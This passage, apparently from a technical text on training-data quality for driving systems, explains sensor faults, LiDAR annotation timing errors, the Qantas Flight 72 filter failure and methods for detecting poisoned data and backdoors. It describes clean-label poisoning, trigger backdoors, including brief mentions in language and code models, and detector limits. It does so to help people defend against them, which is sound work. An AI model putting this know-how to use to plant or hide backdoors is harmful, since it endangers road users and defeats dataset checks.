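They compared a classification tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no checks to the features, with a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 such trees. With clean training data and both features, the tree classified the accumulator (a store of hydraulic pressure) correctly in 93 percent of tests and the forest in 98 percent.

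Even a large fault in one sensor hardly changed the accuracy of either model. However, Adams and colleagues averaged this result over all the sensors, which could hide a sharp drop for one or two important ones. They then corrupted the sensors one after another, starting with the least important. Noise did no visible harm to models that used only means until it affected more than ten sensors, but models that used only variances got worse almost at once. Offsets quickly reduced the accuracy of the models that used means but did not affect those that used variances. Starting with the most important sensors gave the same overall pattern.

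Noise did eventually harm the means because a finite number of readings doesn't cancel it completely. Over *T* readings, it leaves an error of about *τ*/√*T* in the mean. Some sensors on the rig took 100 readings a second and others took one, so over the same period, the same noise leaves ten times as much error in a slow sensor's mean as in a fast one's.

The size of the fault also made little difference, perhaps because a tree relies on yes-or-no tests. Suppose a sensor's mean reading is below 0.5 for a sound pump and between 0.5 and 1 for a leaking one. An offset of 1 throughout the training data moves the learned threshold to 1.5. Every clean reading then falls below the threshold and the tree classifies every pump as sound, so an offset of 2 could do no further harm. Because the offset preserves the differences between training examples, the sensor looks as informative as before. A test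 on recordings held back from the same rig would miss the problem, just as a random split can miss poisoning.

Adams and colleagues conclude that larger feature sets and more complex models may be better where sensor faults are likely. In their results, models with both features lost accuracy more slowly than models using only the vulnerable one, and the forest held up better than the tree. Such models need more computing power, which conflicts with efforts to run them on small, cheap hardware.

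Very little of this carries over directly to driving. The 17 sensors observed one machine and probably overlapped a good deal, so the model could do without any one of them. If only a car's left camera can see a cyclist, no other sensor can replace it. Driving models also learn from images and point clouds instead of means and variances, and Adams and colleagues tested only offset and noise faults, and no neural networks. In their experiment each chosen sensor was faulty in every training recording, whereas in a fleet one car in fifty might have the defect. But the damage from a fault probably depends on what the model extracts from the signal in other systems too. A slightly overbright image may not affect a detector that relies on edges, while blur could hide a distant cyclist from it even if average brightness stays the same.

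The labels in the hydraulic data described the known condition of the parts, so the added faults left them correct. Driving labels, however, usually come from the sensor data itself, so an error in the data can also end up in the label.

### When a sensing error becomes a label error

A rotating LiDAR takes about a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings, so it measures different objects at different times. Driving datasets, however, give the positions of all objects at one reference time per scan. An annotator marks each object by fitting a 3D box around its points. If the LiDAR measured a car 30 milliseconds after the reference time, the box shows where the car was at that later time. The position error is *vδ*, where *v* is the object's speed and *δ* is the time difference. For a difference of 30 milliseconds, the error is 15 centimetres for a cyclist at 5 metres per second and 0.9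 metres for a car at 30 metres per second. The car's error could reach 3 metres if the difference were a full scan.

The error arises in this case because the annotation process ignores the sensor's timestamps, so even an annotator who fits every box perfectly will produce it. The sensor has no fault, and its timestamps may be correct.

*Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) examines ten sequences each from Argoverse 2, MAN TruckScenes and a private dataset for this error. The method estimates each object's speed, acceleration and turning rate over several scans. It uses these estimates to move every LiDAR point to where it would have been at the reference time. A search then adjusts the boxes until they fit the moved points closely and follow a path that a real vehicle could drive.

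The original boxes were up to 2.5 metres from the corrected ones. Several patterns point to timing as the cause. The differences lay mostly along the direction of travel and grew with the object's speed, but not with its distance from the recording car. The direction of the error also matched when the points were measured. Argoverse 2 includes points measured after the reference time, and its boxes tended to be too far forward. In the other two datasets, the LiDARs scanned the busiest part of the road before the reference time, and the boxes tended to be too far back. A developer who merged Argoverse 2 with one of the others would train on contradictory labels.

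The corrected boxes contained 18 to 30 percent more of the moved points than the originals. The method searches for boxes that contain as many of these points as possible, so this increase is only limited evidence that the corrected boxes are more accurate. Justo Miro and colleagues had no independent measurement of the objects' true positions. They also chose the ten Argoverse 2 sequences with the fastest traffic, so errors this large are unlikely to be typical of the whole dataset.

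To see how much such errors matter, they tested VoxelNeXt, an object detector already trained on Argoverse 2, after randomly shifting the boxes in the validation set by distances similar to those they had measured. The detector's average precision fell from 30.5 to 26.0. This drop of 4.5 points is larger than the 2.3 points by which VoxelNeXt had beaten its predecessor, FSD (30.5 to 28.2), when it became the best method on this benchmark. Label errors can therefore affect a score more than the choice between two leading detectors.

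The experiment does not show that FSD is the better detector, because Justo Miro and colleagues did not score FSD against the shifted boxes, where its score might have dropped just as much. Random shifts may also affect a score differently from the real errors, which push fast objects in a consistent direction. A detector trained on boxes that are too far forward may learn to place its own boxes too far forward, which would raise its score on a test set with the same bias.

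Justo Miro and colleagues suggest that errors in training labels could reduce real-world performance by similar amounts, but they did not retrain a detector on corrected boxes to test this. Their guess is reasonable for fast traffic, where a car that appears a metre further back than it is could affect a decision to change lanes. For parked cars and pedestrians, the timing error is close to zero.

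### Qantas Flight 72

A developer who finds a strange value in a recording can check what came before and after it, but a system acting on live data has to decide at once whether to use the value. Its filter for bad readings can also go wrong. In one of the best-documented cases, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 twice pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed the accident in its final report, *In-flight upset* (2011).

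The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet with 303 passengers and 12 crew. Three identical units supplied its computers with data on airspeed, altitude and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the flight control computers were designed to push the nose down when the angle was too high.

At about 12:40 local time, unit 1 began sending false values at irregular intervals. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later. The crew received warnings that the aircraft was flying too slowly and others that it was too fast, and the captain turned to the standby instruments. Switching off the air data from unit 1 would have prevented what followed, but the crew received no message instructing them to do so.

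Two minutes after the first false values, the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost 690 feet before he returned it to its earlier altitude. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. More than 60 passengers had been seated with their seat belts unfastened.

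The computers had a filter against this kind of bad data. They compared the angle of attack values from the three units 25 times a second. For most other quantities they used the middle of the three values, which a single bad unit cannot distort much. For the angle of attack they used the average of units 1 and 2, because the sensors for units 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the fuselage. In a sideslip both could be wrong in the same way, which would make the middle value wrong even if the left sensor was correct.

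Two rules protected this average. If unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted longer than one second, they rejected the unit for the rest of the flight. Neither a single short spike nor a value that stayed wrong therefore had any effect.

The weakness was in the return to normal operation. When the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted the next average without comparing it with the third unit or limiting how fast it could change. A second spike at that moment went straight through. Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulation with the following sequence:

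| Moment | Angle from unit 1 | Angle from unit 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | About 2° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| First spike | False high value | 2.3° | 2.3° (last good value) |
| 1.2 seconds later, during another spike | 50.6° | 2.3° | About 26° |
| About 0.4 seconds after that | Normal again | 2.3° | Falling slowly from 26° |

The slow fall in the last row came from another safeguard. The computers limited how quickly the average could change, so that a sudden jump would have little effect. Once the false value had entered the average, the same limit slowed the return to the correct value. For about 1.8 seconds the computers responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall and overrode the captain. The combined commands of two protective functions moved the elevators (the tail surfaces that tilt the nose up or down) by ten degrees. A larger error might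 have done less damage, because above 30 degrees the computers would have switched to a simpler mode in which one of the two functions was inactive.

The 50.6-degree value was altitude data mislabelled as angle of attack. The unit sent each measurement as a row of binary digits with a label identifying the quantity. In angle-of-attack data, one digit represents 45 degrees and another, three places lower, represents 5.625 degrees. In altitude data, the same two digits represent 32,768 and 4,096 feet. At 37,000 feet both digits are one, so a computer that reads them as an angle gets 50.625 degrees. The ATSB found similar matches in other quantities, although some spikes did not match any altitude at the time.

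Investigators never found out what made the unit mix up its data. They judged a software bug, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference all unlikely, and had too little evidence to say whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip. The unit worked normally after a restart and passed extensive tests. It had done the same thing on a flight in 2006, and another unit did it in December 2008. These three were the only known cases in 128 million hours of operation. The fault is hard to classify as either transient or permanent, because it lasted until somebody switched the unit off and then left no trace.

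The unit also marked most of its false air data as valid, since its self-tests did not cover this kind of error. Anyone who later cleaned the recording by deleting only the values marked invalid would have kept the spikes. The flight recorder missed many of them in any case, because it stored the angle once a second while the unit sent it 16 times a second. (The report's text gives the number of recorded spikes as 42, but its table adds up to 55.)

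Airbus had introduced the weakness when it redesigned the filter after a problem in flight tests in the early 1990s. The company's safety analysis had considered a pitch-down caused by a falsely high angle of attack, but not one that arose in this way. The filter still stopped almost all the spikes on Flight 72, and no similar pitch-down had occurred in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. That rate was within the limit regulators allowed for a hazardous failure.

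After the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off a unit that showed these symptoms. The crew in December 2008 did so within 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down. Airbus then removed the 1.2-second rule and added a check for values that jump back and forth.

The A330's computers followed fixed rules rather than a learned model, but a car or drone that holds its last good reading and then resumes using live data could fail in the same way. The ATSB advised designers of safety-critical systems to examine how different inputs affect each mode of operation, and especially transitions between modes. For a filter like this one, that means testing pairs of spikes at many intervals, because the old design would have passed any test with a single spike.

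## Checking a dataset before training

A developer with a recorded dataset can spend weeks checking it and can reject a bad batch before any model learns from it. Some checks depend on others, so their order matters. For instance, if two sensors' clocks disagree, the developer can't tell whether a mismatch between the sensors comes from a bad mounting angle. The table lists the checks in a workable order, roughly from least to most effort.

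| Step | Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance and hashes | Files that changed after signing, data of unknown origin | Anything that was already wrong at signing |
| 2 | File, range and timing checks | Missing frames, impossible values, frozen sensors, gaps in the timestamps | Plausible wrong values, such as a small offset or a constant delay |
| 3 | Agreement between sensors | Misaligned or late sensors, points with no counterpart in the image | Errors that the sensors share, real objects that an attacker put there |
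| 4 | Duplicates and coverage | Repeated scenes, overlap between training and test data, missing conditions | Bad data in well-covered conditions |
| 5 | Label audit | Missing, misplaced and wrong labels | Clean-label poisoning, objects that reviewers and detectors both overlook |
| 6 | Trial training run | Damage that lowers accuracy on trusted data | Backdoors, attacks on a few chosen inputs |

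### What data quality means

The ISO/IEC 5259 series of international standards covers data quality for machine learning. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) quotes a definition from the series, under which data have quality if they fulfil "the organization's data requirements for a specific context". The same daylight recordings of motorways may therefore suit a lane-keeping model and be useless for a delivery robot. The developer also has to write the requirements down before checking the data. Unless a rule states how small or hidden a cyclist must be for annotators to skip it, nobody can say whether a missing box is an error.

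Part 2 of the series (ISO, 2024) lists 23 quality characteristics. Five describe the data alone: accuracy, completeness, consistency, credibility and currentness (whether the data are of the right age). Others, such as balance, diversity and representativeness, matter mostly for machine learning. None of the 23 names refers to tampering, although credibility and traceability come close.

Most of the standard's measures are simple ratios, as Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, explain:

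*X* = *A*/*B*,

where *B* is the number of items to which a requirement applies and *A* is the number that meet it. If a camera should have recorded 600 frames in a minute and the folder contains 588, completeness is 588/600 = 0.98. The ratio gives no indication of where the gaps are. The 12 missing frames could be scattered over the minute, or they could be the 1.2 seconds in which a cyclist crossed the road.

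Jung and colleagues found that hardly anyone uses these measures, because the standards don't settle how to obtain *A*. For example, one measure counts the "syntactically accurate" values in a dataset, but the standards don't say how to test a value for this. Their software, dqmeasure, computes 20 of the measures for data in tables. It can learn the limits it needs from a clean reference dataset, and in their experiments the scores fell steadily as they added more errors. Images and point clouds would need other software. The method also depends on the reference data being clean. If the data came from a car with a faulty gyroscope, the software would accept the fault as normal.

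### Provenance and hashes

The May 2025 guidance from the NSA, CISA, the FBI and their partners starts with the origin of the data. The agencies recommend a signed provenance database in which people can add entries but cannot alter old ones. For a driving dataset, an entry could list the car, the sensors' serial numbers, the calibration file, the upload account and the annotator.

The agencies also recommend hashes, the short codes introduced earlier. With a modern hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. So for a hash function *H*,

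if *H*(file today) = *H*(file at signing), then file today = file at signing.

An attacker who can replace a file could also replace a hash stored next to it, so the hash needs a digital signature. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature from the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the private key, the attacker can't produce a valid signature for an altered file. The agencies advise signing the original data and having each person who revises it sign the revision.

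The formula compares one file with another and includes nothing about what was actually in the street, so a hash cannot detect errors that were present before it was computed. Suppose a camera slips in its mount, and the car then uploads its recordings for the developer to sign. The hash will match for years even though the camera angle is wrong. If a bribed annotator removed the cyclists' labels before the developer signed the data, the signature protects the poisoned labels against correction by anyone without authority to change them. Computing the hash in the car helps a little because it also covers upload and storage, but the labels don't exist yet at that point and need their own signature.

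The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), one of the partners, published the same guidance with its rules for training. Each time a training run opens the database, the developer should verify its certificate. If the check fails, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database for changes. The developer should add any cropped or resized images it keeps as new entries with a note of the change, because their hashes will no longer match those of the originals.

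Checking hashes catches one cheap form of poisoning. Some public image collections are only lists of web links. When the owner of a linked site lets its domain expire, an attacker can buy it and put a different picture at the same link. The agencies estimate that gaining enough control of such a dataset to poison it usually costs about $1,000, and in one case $60. If the curator recorded a hash of each picture when compiling the list, a developer who checks the hashes on download will notice the swap. The check won't detect a picture that was already harmful when the curator added it.

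The guidance also advises developers to consider asking suppliers for a formal certificate that their datasets contain no known compromised data. The certificate has limited value because it covers only what is known, and a supplier who has never looked for a backdoor can sign it honestly.

### File, range and timing checks

Software can do most of this step automatically. It opens every file, counts the frames and checks each value against limits. Where possible, these limits should come from the sensor's specification or from physics.

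Range limits alone miss some bad readings. The spike in the previous section was a speed of 47 m/s between readings of 10.2 and 10.6. Some cars can drive that fast, so the value passes a range check. A limit on the rate of change catches it, because at ten readings a second the jump would require an acceleration of 368 m/s². A sensor stuck at 10.2 m/s passes both tests, so the software also has to check for repeated values. That check must account for whether the car was parked, because a working speed sensor repeats the same value then too. The sensor's own validity flags can't replace these tests, as the faulty unit on Flight 72 marked most of its false air data as valid.

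A change of units can also go unnoticed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the example of a data pipeline that switches from miles to kilometres. A speed of 50 miles per hour becomes 80, which is still a possible speed. Comparing the new batch with older recordings would show that typical speeds had risen by 60 percent.

The software checks that timestamps are in order and evenly spaced. It also checks that each LiDAR point has its own timestamp, because without these the boxes around fast objects may be misplaced. A constant delay, such as every camera frame being 50 milliseconds late, leaves the spacing even, so finding it requires a second sensor.

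### Agreement between sensors

A developer can project LiDAR points onto the camera image and check whether the points from a lamp post land on the lamp post. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, quote a research engineer who projected annotations onto the image and found that some missed the object. The pattern of the mismatch helps identify its cause. A wrong mounting angle shifts everything, even when the recording car and its surroundings are still, whereas a late timestamp shifts only what moves relative to the sensor, and the shift grows with speed.

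When two sensors disagree, finding out which is wrong takes a third sensor or a measured target. The section on sensor tools describes the residual tests that do this systematically. Sensors can also agree and both be wrong, for example if they share a clock or if the same mechanic entered both mounting angles from the wrong corner of the car.

This step may also expose crude tampering. If someone edits only the point cloud, as in the Mirage experiment, the added points may not match anything in the image. The step won't expose an attacker who attaches a real object to a real car, because every sensor will record the object correctly.

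### Duplicates and coverage

*A Survey on Data Quality Dimensions and Tools for Machine Learning* (2024) treats repeated examples as a particular concern when they appear in both the training and the test data. Comparing hashes finds exact copies quickly but misses a copy if even one pixel has changed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend fuzzy matching or clustering to find near-duplicates.

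Driving data are full of near-duplicates. A car that waits at a red light for a minute and records ten frames a second produces 600 almost identical images. If the developer randomly sets aside a fifth of the data for testing, about 120 of those images end up in the test set, and the model trains on near-copies of them. The developer can avoid this by assigning whole drives, or better still whole districts, to either training or testing. Deleting every near-duplicate would be a mistake if the model has to learn how objects move from one frame to the next.

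A dataset can also have poor coverage, meaning that it lacks examples the model needs. Reis and colleagues name four ISO characteristics that depend on which recordings a developer chooses to keep. Relevance is suitability for the task, balance is how evenly the dataset covers different kinds of object or situation, diversity is how much the examples differ, and similarity is how closely they resemble each other. They point to existing measures for diversity and similarity but leave comparing these measures to future work. Counting the examples of particular situations, such as cyclists at night in rain, is a useful start. If the dataset has only a few rainy nights, copying them several times doesn't adequately fix the shortage and can make the model worse.

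Object counts rely on the labels. If one supplier's recordings contain half as many labelled cyclists per kilometre as another's from the same streets, there may have been fewer cyclists when that supplier recorded, or someone may have left some unlabelled. The only way to tell is to check the images.

### How label errors arise

Saeeda and colleagues interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes about annotation for driving systems. They grouped the problems into 18 types, of which six concern completeness, five accuracy and seven consistency.

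Many of the errors began before annotation started. Carmakers' requirements passed through several suppliers and arrived incomplete or altered. One expert objected to 140-page guidelines, and another complained that the rules didn't define which pedestrians were "relevant". A class list from the United States had no entry for trams. Annotators often didn't know what the labels were for, and where there was no system for reporting problems back, the same mistakes recurred. Thorough manual review would have caught more errors, but the experts considered it too expensive for the volume of data.

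These causes matter for detection because they produce different patterns of error. A tired annotator makes scattered mistakes that partly cancel out in training, but a bad instruction produces the same mistake every time, and the model learns it. One expert mentioned subsets, such as red cars, that annotators had labelled wrongly throughout, perhaps because a supervisor had read the rules differently. In the data, such an error would look just like the attack on cyclists in yellow jackets.

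Saeeda and colleagues counted how often experts mentioned each problem, so their study can't show how often each one occurred. They also dropped problems with three mentions or fewer. Deliberate mislabelling is not among the 18 error types, which may mean that it is rare or that nobody was looking for it.

### Finding label errors

Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang described in 2021, uses a classifier to find wrong class labels. The developer divides the data into, say, five parts and trains the classifier on four of them to predict the fifth. After five rounds, every example has a prediction from a model that never saw its label. Each class *j* then gets its own threshold:

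*t*ⱼ = average predicted probability of class *j* among the examples labelled *j*.

For each example, the method takes the classes whose predicted probability reaches their own thresholds and picks the most probable one. If this class differs from the label, the example is suspect.

Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for cars and 0.6 for vans, because the classifier is usually less sure about vans. An image labelled "van" is suspect if its car probability is 0.93. If its car probability is 0.7 and its van probability is 0.25, it reaches neither threshold, so the method doesn't flag it. An image labelled "car" is suspect if its van probability is 0.65, although a car probability of 0.65 would be too low to make a "van" label suspect. Counting the suspects for each pair of classes gives an estimate of how often annotators confuse them.

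The method assumes that the risk of a wrong label depends on the class, not the individual image. An attacker can easily break this assumption. If every cyclist in a yellow jacket is labeled "pedestrian", the classifier learns that rule from four parts of the data and predicts the same wrong label in the fifth. Confident learning in this form also checks only existing labels, so it can't find a cyclist for whom nobody drew a box.

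Detector-based review can find missing or misplaced boxes in a dataset's labels. An object detector draws its own boxes on the images, and software compares them with the existing labels. When the detector finds an object that the labels lack, or places a box differently, the software adds the case to a list ranked by how likely each case is to be a label error. People then work through the list from the top.

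### What re-annotation found in KITTI

Measuring how well such tools work requires knowing where the errors are. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) had people search 1,497 KITTI images again for pedestrians. The original labels contained 896 pedestrians. At least 11 people answered short questions about each candidate, such as whether it was a real human and what the person was doing, and their answers gave a probability that it was a pedestrian.

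On a strict count, 97 pedestrians had no box and 109 had a badly placed one. This count included only boxes at least 25 pixels tall with a probability of 0.8 or more, and it excluded the regions that KITTI marks as "don't care". The rate is 206/(206 + 896), or about 18.7 percent, the basis for the study's headline figure that at least 18 percent of pedestrian annotations were missing or inaccurate. Without these restrictions, the rate is 49 percent.

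Penquitt and colleagues then tested how many errors the tools could find. Their main comparison, which included the "don't care" regions, contained 330 errors. Boxes from the YOLOX detector covered at most 186 of them and boxes from Cascade R-CNN covered 260, so the detectors missed 44 and 21 percent respectively. When the comparison also included very small pedestrians, up to 66 percent of the errors went undetected. Better ranking software would hardly help with these, because it can only rank boxes that the detector has drawn.

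Penquitt and colleagues concluded that low-quality review of labels adds more errors than it removes. In their quick version, 11 people answered "Is it a pedestrian?" for each box. This took about 38 seconds per box in total, slightly less than drawing a box from scratch, but introduced several hundred new errors. Their most careful version took 125 seconds per box.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, September 2026) extended the work to seven KITTI classes and three other datasets. The number of labelled objects in KITTI rose from 39,597 to 63,348, an increase of 60 percent. This is not an error rate, because most of the new objects were small or lay in regions that KITTI's original annotators had been free to ignore. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the reviewers largely agreed, missing boxes came to 2.4 percent of the original labels,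 misplaced boxes to 5.5 percent and wrong classes to 1.2 percent. Which figure is relevant depends on the written requirements. If a car has to react to a distant child, for example, the small boxes are needed.

In the 2026 study, sorting the unmatched boxes by the detector's confidence found 62 percent of the label errors in KITTI, and 57 percent of the cases it flagged were real errors. ObjectLab, a specialised tool, found 34 percent, and 41 percent of its flags were correct. Checking every unmatched box would have found nearly all the errors, but fewer than 2 percent of the checks would have found one. Earlier tests had mostly used artificial label errors, on which specialised tools do better. For most of their comparisons, Penquitt and colleagues used Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from text descriptions. A detector trained on the dataset under review is riskier because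 it may have learned to overlook the same objects as the annotators.

### What automatic labelling changes

When software drafts the labels, people only correct them. The software doesn't make mistakes from fatigue, but it repeats the same mistake in every similar scene. One expert interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues said that annotators trusted the tools too much and approved their output without properly checking it.

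The 2026 study measured part of this effect by showing some reviewers a suggested class and others none. The suggestion raised that class's average share of the votes by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO, a general image dataset, and by 6.1 points for Cityscapes street scenes. The share did not increase in KITTI. People seem to accept a suggestion mainly when the object is hard to identify, which is when a second opinion would be most useful.

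A sensible precaution is to have people label a random sample without seeing the draft labels, then compare the two sets of labels. This also checks for missing boxes, which people can easily overlook when correcting the boxes already on the screen.

### How many items to inspect

Suppose a share *p* of a large dataset is bad and an inspector checks *n* randomly chosen items. Each item is good with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability of finding at least one bad item is

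1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For this to reach 95 percent, *n* must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p*.

| Share of bad items | Items to inspect | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 598 | 10 hours |
| 0.005 percent | About 59,900 | 1,000 hours |

Parsons and Li used the rate of 0.5 percent in Mirage. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, a poisoned share of 0.00016 percent of the text was enough for the largest language models. At that rate, the sample would have to contain about 1.9 million items.

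A dataset can also contain many bad items even when a sample of it has none. If an inspector checks 598 items and finds nothing wrong, the developer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.5 percent of all the items are bad. In a large fleet dataset, 0.5 percent can be tens of thousands of frames.

Provenance records can make the search much shorter when the errors come from one source. Suppose 200 cars contributed equal numbers of frames and one car had a crooked camera throughout. Its frames make up 0.5 percent of the dataset, so a random search needs 598 frames for a 95 percent chance of including a bad one. Checking one frame from each car takes only 200 frames and is certain to include a bad one. This method also works for annotators, suppliers and recording weeks, provided that the error affects everything from that source.

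This calculation assumes that the inspector recognises every bad item in the sample. If he recognises only a share *r* of them, *p* in the formula becomes *pr*. If 0.5 percent of the items are bad, an inspector who recognises half of them needs to check 1,197 items instead of 598. An attacker who uses clean-label poisoning tries to reduce *r* to zero, in which case no sample is large enough.

### A trial training run

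As a last check, the developer trains a model on the dataset and tests it on data from a separate source, because a test set split off from the same collection would share its errors. Ideally, cars with recently calibrated sensors recorded the test data, a different team labelled it, and the developer has since kept it digitally signed and out of all training.

A developer can judge a new batch of data better by training one model with it and one without it than by relying on a single score. Both runs should be repeated a few times, since scores vary with the random starting values. The developer should also look at results for subgroups, although figures for small subgroups are noisy. If the test set contains 200 cyclists and the model detects 90 percent of them, the standard error of the recall is √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or about 2 percentage points, so a drop of 3 points could easily be due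 to chance.

Test labels need at least as much care as training labels. With KITTI's original labels, RT-DETR, a detector trained on that dataset, had an average precision of 78.5 and Grounding DINO had 29.2. With the new labels from 2026, RT-DETR fell to 27.3 and Grounding DINO rose to 39.4. The two models changed places on KITTI, although Penquitt and colleagues write that rankings stayed largely stable across their datasets. RT-DETR probably fell partly because it had learned KITTI's rules about which objects to ignore, and those rules are not errors. Even so, a developer who used the original labels for a trial run would have rewarded a model for overlooking the same objects as the annotators.

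A trial run will miss a backdoor, as will any accuracy test that doesn't include the trigger. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest adding clean data during training so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples. This is likely to work better against flipped labels than against backdoors, judging by the experiments on language models.

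## Tools that look for poisoned training data

Researchers have built several kinds of tool to find backdoors that a trial training run misses. A developer who has the dataset can search for examples that a trained model processes differently from the rest of their class. One who has only a finished model, perhaps from a supplier, can try to reconstruct the backdoor's trigger. Before training, a developer can also split the data among many models so that a few poisoned examples cannot decide the result.

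The best-known methods date from 2018 to 2020, and their inventors tested them mostly on small images with one label each. Later tests were less favourable, and few used driving data.

### Searching the dataset

The simplest approach is outlier removal, which deletes the examples that differ most from the rest of their class. It works badly on raw images because a picture of a cyclist at night differs far more from one taken at noon than either does from a copy with a small sticker added. Most tools therefore compare features, the numbers that a trained network computes from an image shortly before it assigns a class. A network with a backdoor has to react strongly to the trigger, so the trigger should be easier to find in the features than in the pixels.

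Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) applied this idea in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They trained a network on the suspect data, recorded its features for every training image and condensed them to ten numbers per image. They then used k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide the images of each class into two groups. If somebody has added stop signs with a sticker to the class "speed limit", the network assigns that class for two different reasons, and the groups should separate the real speed limit signs from the stop signs.

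K-means always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so the developer has to decide whether one of them is poison. The most reliable check was to leave a group out, train a new model on the remaining data and use it to classify that group. If the group is poison, the new model has not learned the trigger and should recognise the stickered stop signs as stop signs. If the new model's labels mostly match the existing ones, the group is probably legitimate.

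On a dataset of American traffic signs, the clustering separated poisoned from clean images without error when 15 or 33 percent of the class was poisoned. Chen and colleagues could not test 10 percent or less because the backdoor did not work at those levels. They also tried quicker checks that need no second model, with mixed results. One check scored how well two groups fit the data, but for the varied class of warning signs the score was 0.09 both with and without poison. The retraining check clearly distinguished the two cases.

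The retraining check works only when the poisoned examples are mislabelled. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples labelled as cars really are cars, so the new model classifies them as cars and the group passes. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a defence against some clean-label attacks that compares each example with its nearest neighbours in feature space. It also notes that subtle triggers, such as a single changed pixel, may leave poisoned and clean features too close together to separate.

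### Spectral signatures step by step

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for the direction in which the features of a class vary most. If a class contains a distant group of poisoned examples, that direction should point towards them. The method has five steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and extract the features *rᵢ* of every example in a class.
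2. Subtract the class average *r̄* from each, so that the features are centred on zero.
3. Find the main direction of variation, *v*, with a singular value decomposition, a standard calculation in linear algebra.
4. Give each example the score *sᵢ* = ((*rᵢ* − *r̄*) · *v*)², its squared projection on that direction.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, repeat this for every class and train a new network on what is left.

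In a simple example, six images are labelled "car" and each has two features. Their average is (1, 1), and after centring they vary most along the diagonal, so *v* is about (0.71, 0.71).

| Image | Features | After centring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | 0.5 |
| Clean | (−1, 0) | (−2, −1) | 4.5 |
| Clean | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Clean | (0, −1) | (−1, −2) | 4.5 |
| Clean | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) | 2 |
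| Poisoned | (6, 6) | (5, 5) | 50 |

The developer has to guess the maximum number of poisoned examples, and the method removes one and a half times that number from each class. Tran and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small images in ten classes, after adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. In most runs, the method left few or no poisoned images. In the worst run in their main results, 57 of 250 remained, but the attack success rate still fell from 74 to 2 percent after retraining.

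The method also removes clean data. With a guess of 250 poisoned images, it deletes 375 images from each of the ten classes, 3,750 in all, and at least 3,500 of them are clean. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, but in a driving dataset the highest-scoring examples in a clean class could be the rare ones, such as cyclists on cargo bikes, which the developer most needs to keep.

The method also becomes weaker as the poisoning rate falls. If a share *ε* of the class is poisoned and the poisoned group's centre lies at a distance *d* from the clean one, the poison adds

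*ε*(1 − *ε*)*d*²

to the variance along the line between them. At 10 percent that is 0.09*d*², but at 0.5 percent it is only about 0.005*d*². The poisoned group would have to lie more than four times as far away to have the same effect. Otherwise the main direction may reflect an ordinary difference, such as that between front and rear views of cars, and the poisoned examples get unremarkable scores. Natural variety isn't always a problem, though. When Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class, the method still removed nearly all the poison.

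Spectral signatures had mixed results against clean-label attacks. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on an attack whose poisoned images don't show the trigger. The target class contained 100 poisoned images, and the method flagged 135 images in it. In most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images was poisoned, even though the researchers had specified which class to search. The method removed most of the damage from a different clean-label attack, described below.

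A more recent study, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), applied the method to models that process program code. All the attacks in the study succeeded every time, even at a poisoning rate of 1 percent. This is worrying because a low rate makes the poison harder to find but evidently does not have to weaken the attack.

### Reconstructing the trigger from a model

A developer who buys a trained model may never see the data it was trained on. According to the University of Idaho's *Lecture 10 Defenses against Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it is more realistic to assume that a defender has access to the model than to the poisoned data. Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced the best-known tool for this case in *Neural Cleanse* (2019).

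For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign that class to almost any image. Turning every traffic sign into a "yield" sign normally takes a large pattern. If the model has a backdoor for that class, a pattern about the size of the trigger is enough. The tool compares the sizes with

anomaly index = (*m* − *s*)/*D*,

where *s* is the size of the pattern for one class, *m* is the median over all classes and *D* is a measure of the typical distance from that median. On a backdoored classifier for German traffic signs, the median was 64.5, *D* was 13.2 and the pattern for one class had a size of only 16.1. Its index was therefore 3.7, well above the usual warning level of 2.

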